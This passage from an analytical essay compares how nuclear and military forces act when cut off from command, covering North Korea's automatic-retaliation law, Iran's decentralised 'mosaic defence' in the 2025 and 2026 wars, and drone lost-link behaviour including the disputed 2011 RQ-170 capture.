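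| Independent evidence | American radio near the surface, none when deep, and the sight of the ships after surfacing | Naval broadcasts, civilian radio and foreign stations |

In both cases, the people on board could fire without a message from home because their weapons lacked permissive action links. The British commander loses little by waiting for better evidence, since his missiles stay usable as long as nobody finds the submarine. Savitsky had less time because he was running out of air and battery power, and he got his best evidence only by surfacing among the ships he feared.

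### What an attacker would have to silence

To make a British commander believe that Russia had destroyed Britain, a third country would have to silence the naval broadcasts and whatever civilian stations the crew checks, for several days if Hennessy is right. Jamming the submarine's own reception requires knowing roughly where it is, and an enemy who knew that could try to sink it. Jamming the transmitters in Britain would leave the British government alive, with days to repair them or ask the Americans to pass on a message.

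The attacker would also have to silence or forge radio broadcasts from several countries at once, because if the crew heard foreign stations reporting a mysterious blackout in Britain, they would know that the country was still there. The attacker would need to produce some sign of a nuclear attack as well. It is hard to see how anyone could do this short of a real nuclear war.

An enemy might find it easier to prevent retaliation. One reader of Naval Gazing suggested that a few nuclear weapons on London and the main military bases could kill everyone with authority over the missiles while most of the population survived. If civilian radio continued, the letter would stay shut. The blog's author replied that the crew should contact the surviving authorities. But transmitting could reveal the submarine's position, and the crew could not be sure of telling a lawful successor from an impostor.

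An attacker who got the letter opened still could not know what it said, or whether the current prime minister had written it. Suppose, for illustration, that the four options were equally likely and that a commander told to use his own judgement would fire half the time. Leaving aside any later order from an ally, the chance of a launch would be 1/4 + (1/4 × 1/2), or three in eight. A country trying to provoke a British strike would be more likely to fail than succeed, while one hoping to destroy Britain without retaliation would run a three-in-eight risk of being hit. Secrecy makes the letter hard to exploit for either purpose, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests for opening it are sound.

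## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation

Unlike Britain, which keeps its prime minister's instructions to a cut-off submarine secret, North Korea published part of its instructions in September 2022. *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022) is the English version, from the state news agency KCNA, of a law that parliament had passed the day before. One clause orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the system for commanding the country's nuclear weapons. On its face, this is a default-to-launch rule with a looser trigger than Perimeter's. The clause refers to a plan that remains secret, so it is hard to know what North Korean officers would do under it.

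### What the clause requires

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on 38 North, the Stimson Center's website about North Korea, quotes the law's official English wording. If the command and control system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an operation plan decided in advance. The law also gives Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. A command organisation, whose members he appoints, helps him make and carry out decisions about them.

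Perimeter's reserve post sends a launch order only if four conditions hold. The North Korean clause has two:

Strike = A and C

Condition A is that hostile forces have attacked, and condition C is that the attack has endangered the command system. Neither requires silent command links, a nuclear explosion or Kim's death. C is a weak safeguard because one bomb in the right place could satisfy both conditions.

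Some translations set an even lower threshold for retaliation. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* (2022), relaying the South Korean agency Yonhap, translates the clause as applying when the system is "in danger of an attack", which would allow a strike before anyone had attacked. KCNA's English version requires an attack, and it is more reliable because the North Korean state issued it.

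A separate part of the law lists five cases in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. One of them, as quoted by NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, is "a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the state leadership". Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, notes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the law also covers attacks that North Korea merely judges to be imminent. Kim could therefore answer a conventional attack on himself with nuclear weapons even without the automatic clause, which matters if he is no longer able to decide.

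### Plans to strike the leadership

South Korea has a plan called Kill Chain for striking first if a North Korean nuclear attack looks imminent, and another called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation. Together they provide for precision strikes on missile launchers and decision-making bodies, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The United States and South Korea have also simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was deteriorating.

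If only Kim can order a launch, an enemy who kills him or cuts him off from his forces may disable the whole arsenal. The 38 North analysts finished a study of this problem in August 2022, a few weeks before the law appeared. They concluded that North Korea would need some way to pass on Kim's authority or his orders, and that every method had a political or military drawback for him.

### How much "placed in danger" could cover

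The clause does not define danger. Suppose technicians in Pyongyang find foreign software on a computer that handles launch orders. Everything still works, and the intruder may only have wanted to read the traffic. One officer could call this espionage, and another an attack that has endangered the command system for months.

An enemy who jams air defences may also block a frequency that carries nuclear orders. Jamming endangers the command system only while it lasts, but the word "immediately" in the law discourages anyone from waiting to see whether it will stop. A conventional strike on a communications site shared by conventional and nuclear forces fits the law's wording even better than jamming does, because it is plainly an attack and it damages the command system whatever the intended target.

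The clause also sets no threshold for damage. Losing one of ten links might endanger the system or cause it only minor disruption, and an officer whose link is dead cannot tell whether the other nine still work.

### What the constitution added in 2026

North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). It revised the constitution again on 23 March 2026, and South Korea's Unification Ministry released the new text in May. Naenara, an official North Korean website, published the full text on 10 November, according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026).

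Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state policy body. In the Institute for the Study of War's translation, he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute writes at one point in its commentary that he "should" delegate, but its translation makes delegation optional.

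Press reports in May went further than the constitution's text. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* relayed a claim that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinated Kim, but Article 89 contains no such requirement. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* supported the claim by quoting a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear policy law, but the quoted sentence is nearly identical to the 2022 clause and looks like a new translation of it. Bulin used a similar headline, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, but correctly attributed the automatic-strike wording to the nuclear policy law.

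Bulin links the constitutional change to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may explain why Kim wanted the power in the constitution, but the automatic clause predates them by more than three years. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judged it highly probable that Article 89 only made public, in broad terms, plans that had existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War treats the article as a new development because North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. Both could be right, since North Korea may have disclosed an old plan for the first time.

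Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, thinks the article serves pre-emptive and rapid strikes as well as retaliation (Kwon, 2026, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*). Park adds that it could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically if Kim were unable to decide.

The text may change again. In late November, Chung (2026) reported in *North Korean legislators break tradition, move major meetings into same month* that a party plenum and a full parliamentary session were planned for a single month. Kim himself emphasized the size of the arsenal that November. On a visit to nuclear plants on the 25th, he praised the growing capacity to produce weapons material, according to *Respected Comrade Kim Jong Un Inspects Nuclear Materials Production* (Pan-African News Wire, 2026), a repost of the state media report.

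### A machine, a prepared order or a warning

The word "automatically" is the main evidence that the clause could describe a machine that launches missiles. The 38 North analysts acknowledge that the wording resembles Perimeter, but they see the command organisation's role throughout the process as a sign that people stay involved.

Reported exercises also suggest that people stay involved. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, describes simulated tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and takes them as evidence that the North is proficient at commanding its nuclear forces and authenticating orders. Troops who practise checking orders presumably expect somebody to send them. But a machine could also send a properly coded order, so the drills don't rule out an automated sender. They are even weaker evidence of what the troops would do if no order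 came.

A second possibility is predelegation under a prepared plan. The 38 North analysts compared five ways in which Kim could arrange for his forces to fire without him:

| Arrangement | Who decides if Kim is gone | Main risk for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody decides afresh, because officers carry out an order he prepared | Enemies still have a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | A named successor | The successor becomes a rival, or chooses not to retaliate |
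| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a strike he has already ordered | He gives the order too late or too early |
| Predelegation | Officers, under conditions he has set | They misjudge the situation |
| Hybrid | Officers for short-range weapons, Kim alone for long-range ones | The officers misjudge, but with fewer weapons |

Some analysts thought North Korea's 2022 law came closest to automatic retaliation. By "automatic" they meant that commanders, not a machine, would carry out an order Kim had given earlier, when he feared an attack. The order would be recorded or written, and the commanders would fire the available weapons from assigned sites at assigned targets without any surviving leader reviewing the plan.

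This would suit a ruler who distrusts his generals, and Kim has replaced senior commanders much more often than his father or grandfather did. Article 89 is the best evidence that he might allow more discretion, but nothing published shows that he has used it. If he died before delegating any authority, the command organisation would have to rely on the 2022 clause and its secret plan.

The clause may also be a declaration meant to deter. North Korea published it in English, and the Arms Control Association reads it as a message that killing the leadership won't neutralise the arsenal. But publication is poor evidence that the plan is a bluff. Since a secret plan cannot deter anyone, Kim would have had to publish something whether or not the plan was real.

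### A conventional strike on a shared relay station

In a hypothetical crisis, the two Koreas have exchanged artillery fire. A South Korean conventional missile destroys a relay station near the front. The planners chose the station because it passes orders to the artillery, and they don't know that it also carries nuclear orders to a short-range missile unit. Kim is alive in a bunker and has not ordered a nuclear strike.

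The unit's commander hears the explosion. His line is dead, and his radio produces only noise, which could come from jamming or a damaged mast. He has seen no nuclear flash. He knows that hostile forces have attacked and that he has lost contact, but not whether Kim is alive, whether other units still have a working line, or whether the enemy was targeting the artillery or his missiles. Nobody has fed him false data, yet he could reasonably conclude that the situation meets both conditions of the clause.

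| What the clause means in practice | What the commander has to go on | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A machine launches | Software that compares the damage with a threshold its designers chose in peacetime | If the damage passes the threshold, the missiles fire or a coded order arrives by another route, and he has little say |
| Each unit holds a prepared order | Kim's plan, with a target and the instruction to strike immediately | He fires, if he decides that the clause applies and his missiles have warheads |
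| Kim has delegated authority to the central command organisation | An instruction to wait for that organisation's order | He holds |
| The clause is only a warning to enemies | A secret instruction to wait for Kim | He holds, unless nobody has told him that the published law is for show |

Predelegation can therefore have opposite results, depending on how far down Kim passes the authority. Giving it to a central body protects against his death but not against a cut cable, which would also stop that body's orders. The Institute for the Study of War similarly notes that mobile missiles, which move to remote areas to survive, may lose contact with their commanders there.

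The condition about warheads is a safeguard in peacetime. The 38 North analysts expected that, with automatic retaliation in place, Kim might store warheads and missiles apart, under separate chains of command, and bring them together only in a crisis. That would remove the safeguard when an enemy is most likely to bomb the relay station.

If the commander did fire, it would be hard to say whether this was a false trigger. It would be one if Kim meant the clause to apply only to an attack on the leadership, but not if he meant it to apply to any attack on a nuclear command link.

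### Deterrence and accidents

The clause gives South Korea a reason not to kill Kim, because his death might no longer prevent a launch. Suppose planners in Seoul think that he will launch with probability *w* if they leave him alone, and that his forces will fire with probability *q* after a strike on him. If the same number of weapons would be fired in either case, a strike reduces the danger only if *q* is smaller than *w*. Kim presumably wants the clause to raise *q*. In an ambiguous crisis, with *w* at 10 percent and *q* at 50 percent, it should deter the planners. But Kill Chain is for moments when a North Korean nuclear attack looks imminent, and if *w* is 90 percent, the same *q* no longer deters them.

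The threat also has to be believable. The 38 North analysts warn that an automatic arrangement may do little to deter a strike on Kim if there are doubts that it would work under the stress of war. He might then feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them.

Vagueness may help to deter a wider range of attacks. Chad O'Carroll, founder of the specialist outlet NK News, suggested in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* that the ambiguous conditions would make American and South Korean planners hesitate. But ambiguity can deter them only from hitting targets they recognise as dangerous, so it cannot protect the relay station, because they don't know that nuclear orders pass through it.

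North Korean officers have to interpret the same vague words with less time and worse information. Jun argues that the automatic clause greatly raises the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. The law also requires the forces to be ready to launch on order in any circumstances, and he expects their safety and command systems to be poor. He worries most about a crisis in which both sides have pre-emptive doctrines and each may read the other's preparations as an attack. The arsenal is also growing. Han puts it at roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough new material each year for another 7 to 18. More weapons on more launchers will probably mean more command links that an enemy could cut by mistake.

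The argument that the law could cause an accidental nuclear war is stronger for attacks on communications, while the argument that it deters enemies is stronger for a deliberate attempt to kill Kim when no nuclear attack is imminent. A narrower trigger, such as his confirmed death or the loss of every link for a stated number of hours, would keep much of that deterrent without letting the loss of a single relay station start a nuclear war. But it would let an enemy work out how much of the command system it could destroy without provoking a strike, which may be why Kim has left the wording vague.

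## Iran after the leadership strikes of 2025 and 2026

No war has tested North Korea's clause on automatic retaliation, but Iran has twice had to fight after losing its top commanders. Israel killed most of them in the opening hours of its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, joint Israeli and US strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the new military leadership. Iran fired its first ballistic missiles in response about 18 hours later in 2025 and about two and a half hours later in 2026.

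Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, attributed Iran's resilience to "mosaic defence", a system in which local commanders can fight on without orders from the capital. He also said that units acting on their own were responsible for a strike on Oman, which was mediating for Iran.

### Eighteen hours in June 2025

Israel's first strikes, before dawn on 13 June 2025, killed Iran's three most senior officers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). They were Mohammad Bagheri, chief of the general staff; Hossein Salami, head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a separate force with its own navy and missiles; and Gholam-Ali Rashid, head of the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, which directs all the forces in wartime. Israel also killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the IRGC Aerospace Force, which runs the missile and drone programmes,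 and the heads of its missile, drone and air-defence branches. Israel deliberately spared the political leaders, so Khamenei could still name successors. Iran had replaced the dead commanders by the end of the day, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

Axios' *How Israeli spies and pilots crippled an Iranian counterstrike* (2025) reports that the Aerospace Force's commanders met in a bunker to coordinate their response once an attack looked imminent. Israel knew the emergency procedure and the location. JNS's *The fatal misstep that cost Iran's leadership dearly*, citing The New York Times, adds that Hajizadeh and his staff had ignored an order not to gather. Other senior commanders had stayed at home because they thought reports of a coming attack were Israeli propaganda. The meeting created a common cause of failure, since one strike could remove the heads of several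 forces together.

American and Israeli officials had braced for a fierce reply that night, but none came at first. Accounts differ on when the first drones came. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Twelve Days of Inferno* puts the first swarm at about 6 a.m., less than three hours after the first strikes, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) reports that Iran launched more than 100 drones after about six hours. Iran fired ballistic missiles in two waves about 18 hours after the attack began. Araghchi later claimed that retaliation had started in under 12 hours, which is true of the drones but not of the missiles.

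Axios attributes the silence to disarray and the loss of the people who could have given the order. The Institute for the Study of War instead points to Israeli attacks on Iran's missile forces. Israel had reportedly built a secret drone base inside Iran and used it to hit missile launchers near Tehran, while its aircraft bombed other missile sites. The institute's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) adds that Iran fired far fewer weapons than it had planned because Israel had destroyed or damaged the launchers and silos.

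The drone launches help distinguish the effects of lost command from those of lost launchers. Israel had also killed the head of the drone force, yet the force launched drones within hours, so someone could still give orders or was acting on old ones. Lost command probably explains the confusion of the first night, and lost launchers probably explain much of the further delay. The paralysis was therefore partial and lasted less than a day.

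### The strikes of 28 February 2026

The second attack began at about 06:35 GMT. Ten minutes later Israeli aircraft struck Iran's leaders, who had again gathered where an enemy could find them. The targets included Khamenei's compound in Tehran, where officials were attending three meetings. The strikes killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the commander of the IRGC, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. The last three died at a meeting of the Defence Council.

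Iran began firing ballistic missiles at Israel and several Gulf states at about 09:05 GMT. Israel's military estimated that Iran had launched about 170 of them. The IRGC said it had aimed at four American bases, in Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Ali Abdollahi, who had run Khatam al-Anbiya since 2025, survived the strikes and continued directing operations throughout the war, according to Soha's *Lãnh tụ tối cao Iran bổ nhiệm 6 nhân sự cấp cao*, a Vietnamese news report.

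| | 13 June 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed at the start | The chief of staff and the heads of the IRGC, Khatam al-Anbiya and the Aerospace Force | The supreme leader, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of the IRGC |
| Still able to give orders | The supreme leader | The head of Khatam al-Anbiya |
| First ballistic missiles | After about 18 hours | After about two and a half hours |
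| First targets | Israel | Israel, and American bases in the Gulf states |

### Why the second reply came faster

The mosaic system alone does not explain the difference, because the IRGC had adopted it in about 2008 and the missiles still took 18 hours in June 2025. Commanders may have widened the instructions after the first war or put them into force sooner, but other things had also changed.

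Iran's commanders dismissed the warnings in 2025, but by the 2026 strikes they had already been through such an attack eight months earlier. There were also public signs that another was coming. The day before the strikes, the American ambassador to Israel told embassy staff that anyone who wanted to leave should do so at once. The Defence Council met anyway, so if anyone in Iran acted on the warning signs, it was lower-ranking people.

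The targets also differed. Israel is more than a thousand kilometres from Iran, but the American bases in the Gulf states are close enough for shorter-range missiles, so more launchers could take part. The headquarters that directs the forces in wartime lost its commander in 2025 but not in 2026, which could explain a fast reply in 2026 without any delegation.

The comparison shows that killing more of a country's leaders doesn't reliably slow its retaliation, but it can't establish how much of the speed came from instructions issued in advance.

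Iran's response to the two attacks is also a poor guide to how nuclear forces would behave, or to what the same Iranian units would have done if an enemy had only jammed their radios in peacetime. Iran's weapons were conventional, and an officer who fires a drone without an order risks far less than one who fires a nuclear missile. Leaders had in fact been killed and bombs were falling across the country, so no unit had to guess from a silent link whether a war had begun.

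### What local commanders could decide

Iranian planners developed the mosaic doctrine in the mid-2000s, after the American invasion of Iraq. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the IRGC from 2007 to 2019, split its command into 31 cells, each able to function if the others were destroyed. Every province has its own IRGC headquarters and chain of command, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that the purpose was to help the provincial forces and their volunteer militia, the Basij, fight off an invading army. If they lost contact with Tehran, they could still make decisions and fight as a coherent force.

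Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) gives the broadest account of the provincial commands' powers, in which each could in theory decide for itself to launch missiles, send out drones, harass ships or mount ambushes. The claim about missiles needs some caution, because a doctrine for guerrilla war against invaders does not obviously give provincial generals control of long-range missiles, which belong to the national Aerospace Force. Araghchi spoke only of "military units", so the units firing on their own may have been missile and drone brigades, and the 31 provincial commands may have played a smaller part than the headlines suggested.

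Iran has not published the instructions. Araghchi called them "general instructions" given in advance and said the leadership had told the forces to be careful about the targets they chose, which implies that units had some choice. Such advance authority is predelegation. If it took effect only when contact failed, it was also a default-to-launch rule, with a condition that any unit could check for itself by looking at the bomb damage. If it took effect as soon as the war began, silence only prevented headquarters from interfering and did not trigger anything.

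The arrangement has a military drawback even when it works. Colin Clarke, director of the Soufan Center, a New York think tank, told RFE/RL that scattered units are harder to find and destroy but achieve less because they cannot concentrate their fire. He expected disciplined units to keep fighting and less experienced ones to fall into confusion.

### The drones at Duqm

On 1 March two drones hit the Omani port of Duqm. One struck a workers' housing unit and injured a man, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks. Three days earlier Oman's foreign minister had been carrying messages between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva. But American forces are allowed to use Duqm under a 2019 agreement.

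Araghchi told Al Jazeera, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on their general instructions.

This could well be true. An instruction written before the war to hit the ports and bases that American forces use would cover Duqm. An officer cut off from Tehran could follow it without knowing that his government now wanted to spare its mediator. On this reading, the strike was not a false trigger, because Iran was at war and the officer's only mistake was his choice of target.

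Mishra, in *‘Not our choice’*, quotes Araghchi as saying that the leadership had "already told" the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If the units were isolated, his account does not explain how they heard this. Either headquarters could still reach at least some of them, or the advice was part of their original instructions and had not worked.

The later strikes make the excuse less convincing. Drones soon came back to Duqm and hit a fuel tank. The General Staff said it had ordered no strike on Oman, which it called a friend and neighbour, but the attacks continued. Months later the IRGC claimed to have destroyed American supply and refuelling facilities at the same port. This shows that Iranian commanders came to regard Duqm as a target worth claiming publicly, though it does not prove that the first strike was deliberate. A minister who needed Oman's help had a strong reason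 to disown the strike, whether or not anyone in Tehran had ordered it.

But Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, took the size of Iran's barrages to mean that central command still worked in the first days. If so, generals in Tehran could have stopped the strikes on Oman and chose not to.

Generals may also have ordered the strike without telling the foreign minister, who is not in the military chain of command. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran’s chain-of-command in chaos*, notes that the IRGC has long run regional operations with considerable autonomy and often takes a harder line than civilian officials. If that is what happened, "Not our choice" would be true of the government and have nothing to do with broken command links.

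A navigation error is the least likely explanation for Duqm, because drones reached the same port more than once. Analysts thought such errors, or a lack of coordination, might help explain the hits on hotels and shopping malls elsewhere in the Gulf. An isolated unit could have decided on the first Duqm strike, but it is hard to believe that one decided on the whole series.

### Attacks that Iran denied

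On 4 March Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile in its border region. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport in Nakhchivan, Azerbaijani territory bordering Iran. RFE/RL reports that the head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims in unusually direct terms. A single missile could easily have strayed, but a drone attack on an airport looks more deliberate, though the decision was not necessarily made in Tehran.

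On 20 March Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father as supreme leader, said that neither Iran nor its allies had carried out the attacks on Oman and Turkey, and that Israel had staged them to turn Iran's neighbours against it. This contradicted Araghchi, who had treated the strike on Duqm in Oman as the work of Iranian units.

Once a headquarters has let its units choose their own targets, its denials carry less weight because it may not know what they have hit. A third party that wants to widen a war could exploit this by staging an attack on a neutral country. Neither the victim nor Tehran could quickly rule out an Iranian unit acting alone. This possibility is not evidence that anyone staged such an attack in 2026.

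### Getting the units to stop

Mosaic defence lets a force keep fighting after the enemy has cut its command links, but an order to stop has to travel over those same links. A unit told to keep firing will continue if that order doesn't arrive. The turn-back rule for American bombers avoided this problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ceasefire order has a 95 percent chance of reaching each of the 31 commands, and that each link fails independently of the others. The chance that all 31 hear it is

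0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. Even at 99 percent per command, the chance is only about 73 percent. One command that has not heard can be enough to break a truce. In a conventional war headquarters can repeat the order until everyone has it, and a late drone does limited harm.

Commanders also have to believe that an order to stop shooting is real. On the first day of the war, hackers took over a popular Iranian prayer app and sent its users messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. President Trump publicly made the same demand and offered immunity to those who surrendered. A provincial commander who unexpectedly received an order to stop had good reason to suspect that the enemy had sent it. Statements from the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, did not help settle the doubt, because he did not appear in public.

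Iran's record of halting its attacks differs between the 2025 and 2026 wars. Both sides violated the ceasefire of 24 June 2025 in its first hours, but it then held until the following February. Khamenei was alive and replacements had filled the top posts, so someone could give the order to stop and Iran's forces could receive it.

The 2026 truce was much less stable. American officials accused Iran of breaking it with drone attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 July Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat to discuss security in the strait. Hilotin writes that reports of Iranian forces hitting targets in Oman followed within a day and raised doubts about whether a single chain of command was directing both the diplomacy and the attacks.

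But the attacks on shipping look like deliberate policy rather than the work of units that had missed an order. The IRGC navy publicly announced that it had closed the strait and had fired a warning shot at a ship on a route it had not approved. Outside observers can't easily distinguish a unit that ignores an order to hold back from one whose commanders never gave that order because they wanted the attacks to continue. It isn't publicly known whether any cut-off unit kept firing after Tehran told it to stop. The strikes on Oman that followed Araghchi's call for care are the nearest thing to evidence, but they fit either explanation.

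Araghchi wrote on X that decentralised defence let Iran decide "when – and how – war will end". Decentralisation does make it harder for an enemy to end the war by killing Iran's leaders. But a government can choose when a war ends only if its forces stop when ordered to, and Araghchi had just said that some of Iran's forces were beyond the government's control.

Killing Iran's commanders and cutting command links also created a problem for Israel and the United States, because any surviving Iranian leader would find it harder to enforce a ceasefire. The two countries could try to kill the provincial commanders too, but their replacements would be even less experienced and no easier for Tehran to reach.

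### The new command of August 2026

Iran fought for more than five months before its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, formally filled the top military posts. Gulf News' *Mojtaba Khamenei’s latest power move* lists six appointments he made on 10 August. Abdollahi became chief of staff of the armed forces, with Kioumars Heydari as his deputy. Ahmad Vahidi took command of the IRGC, with Mostafa Izadi under him. Ali Azmaei became head of the IRGC navy, and Hossein Taeb became head of the Basij. A day earlier, Khamenei had named Mohsen Rezaei, a former head of the IRGC, as his representative on the Supreme National Security Council.

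Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* describes the appointments as closing the gaps that the war had left, but some of those posts already had working commanders. JNS's *Iran’s new command structure is built for the long haul* points out that Vahidi and Azmaei had appeared in public as commanders for months without a decree. Having commanders in place before formally appointing them would have helped Iran to keep fighting, but it also left a cut-off officer with less evidence for checking whether the man giving him an order had the authority to give it.

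Khamenei also told Abdollahi to finish merging the General Staff with Khatam al-Anbiya. Until then the General Staff had set policy and overseen preparations, while Khatam al-Anbiya directed the forces in war. Ali Khamenei had separated the leadership of the two bodies in 2016, though Soha reports that the merger follows a plan he left.

Iranian officials praised decentralisation during the war, but afterwards their new leader moved towards a more centralised command. He may have wanted firmer control over units that had embarrassed Tehran, or just to turn decisions into orders faster. A JNS opinion column for Israeli readers takes the changes as a sign that killing senior commanders will not be enough to paralyse Iran. It predicts that old rivalries between the services will survive the merger.

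A single headquarters should make it easier to direct and restrain units, but it also leaves an enemy with one headquarters to destroy instead of two. The reported decrees do not abolish the 31 provincial commands, so if an enemy destroys the merged headquarters, Iran will presumably fall back again on local commanders and their general instructions.

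## Drones that fly home when the link is lost

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link follows a program, whereas an Iranian officer who lost contact with Tehran in 2026 could still use his own judgement about what his general instructions meant. The aircraft's makers and operators choose this lost-link behaviour before take-off. It is usually something cautious, such as circling, landing or flying back to a stored point, though some newer weapons continue to their target. Flying home is a default-to-hold rule, much like the one that turned American bombers back in the 1960s. A bomber's crew might notice that they were approaching the wrong airfield, but a drone flies to wherever its navigation system places home, so an attacker can try to divert it by falsifying its position.

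### From a lost signal to a landing

Drones that lose their link often wait for a timer to run out before flying home. On drones made by the American company Skydio, the operator sets the length of the countdown beforehand, and it starts when the link drops. While the aircraft tries to reconnect, it hovers if a pilot was steering it by hand, or continues its task if it was flying automatically. When the countdown ends, it starts flying home.

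Drones that share the sky with airliners need a more detailed lost-link plan. According to *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), a Federal Aviation Administration notice to air traffic controllers, the lost-link procedure is part of the flight plan in the aircraft's computer, and a code on the controller's display can show that the link is lost. Pointsixtyfive's copy of later guidance, *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, adds that the procedure should include a route, altitudes, points to circle and places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft.

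Losing the link can be worse for a drone that isn't programmed to fly home. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), researchers jammed the link to a Crazyflie, a tiny drone with no safe mode. It crashed when it was flying autonomously, but when a person was steering, it held the last command and stayed in the air until it received another.

The cautious behaviours are predictable, and each depends on information or conditions that an enemy may be able to change:

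| Lost-link behaviour | What it depends on | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Circle or hover | A way to hold position, and enough fuel or battery | Time to reach the aircraft, or an end to its mission |
| Land where it is | Safe ground below | The aircraft and its payload |
| Fly to a stored point | A correct position, a correct stored point and a clear route | An aircraft that flies somewhere else |

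A drone flying home usually gets its position from GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Its receiver calculates where it is from the timing of radio signals sent by several satellites. The signals are weak, and the civilian ones carry no proof of where they came from. An attacker who broadcasts stronger imitations can make the receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing.

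*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that a drone cannot return home without working GPS. American flight authorisations have not always allowed for this. In *Airspace Authorization Provisions*, a post on a forum for commercial drone pilots, Pitman quoted a standard clause requiring an aircraft to return to a set place and land if it loses either its communications or its GPS signal. He asked how an aircraft that had lost both could comply.

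### The American drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying from Afghanistan. A photograph published by Fox News shows Iranian aerospace commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh with the captured aircraft.

The most detailed Iranian account comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications to "force the bird into autopilot". They then supplied false GPS positions, so the autopilot landed the drone in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, they did not have to break the codes protecting the control link. He said the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

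American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". They could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft in such good condition.

Outside experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* accepted that a jammed RQ-170 would have switched to autopilot and headed back to its base, but they doubted the rest of the hijacking account. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, which Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh thought its air defences could not do. It would then have had to block an encrypted military GPS signal and substitute one that the drone's systems would accept. Most of the experts thought the drone had more likely failed and glided to a rough landing.

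Each of these objections has a possible answer. An aviation website suggested that a Russian system Iran had recently acquired could have detected the drone's radio transmissions, even if radar could not detect the aircraft. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought the hijacking might have been possible with Russian or Chinese help. Some experts thought the drone might have switched from encrypted military GPS to civilian GPS when the military signal was jammed, so Iran would have needed to forge only the unprotected civilian signal. No public source confirms that the RQ-170 was programmed this way.

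The damage doesn't show whether Iran hijacked the drone either. Iran covered the undercarriage with banners when it showed the aircraft on television, and a hidden dent there would fit both a misjudged automatic landing and an unpowered glide. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, argued that a country able to hijack such a drone would keep quiet about it, but the engineer did not at first know that the newspaper would publish what he said. Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reported that some GPS specialists considered the technique possible but would not bet on it, which still seems fair. A malfunction would have required fewer difficult steps, though the aircraft's good condition would then have been luck. Iran may also have jammed the link and then benefited from a fault it did not cause.

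### The test at White Sands

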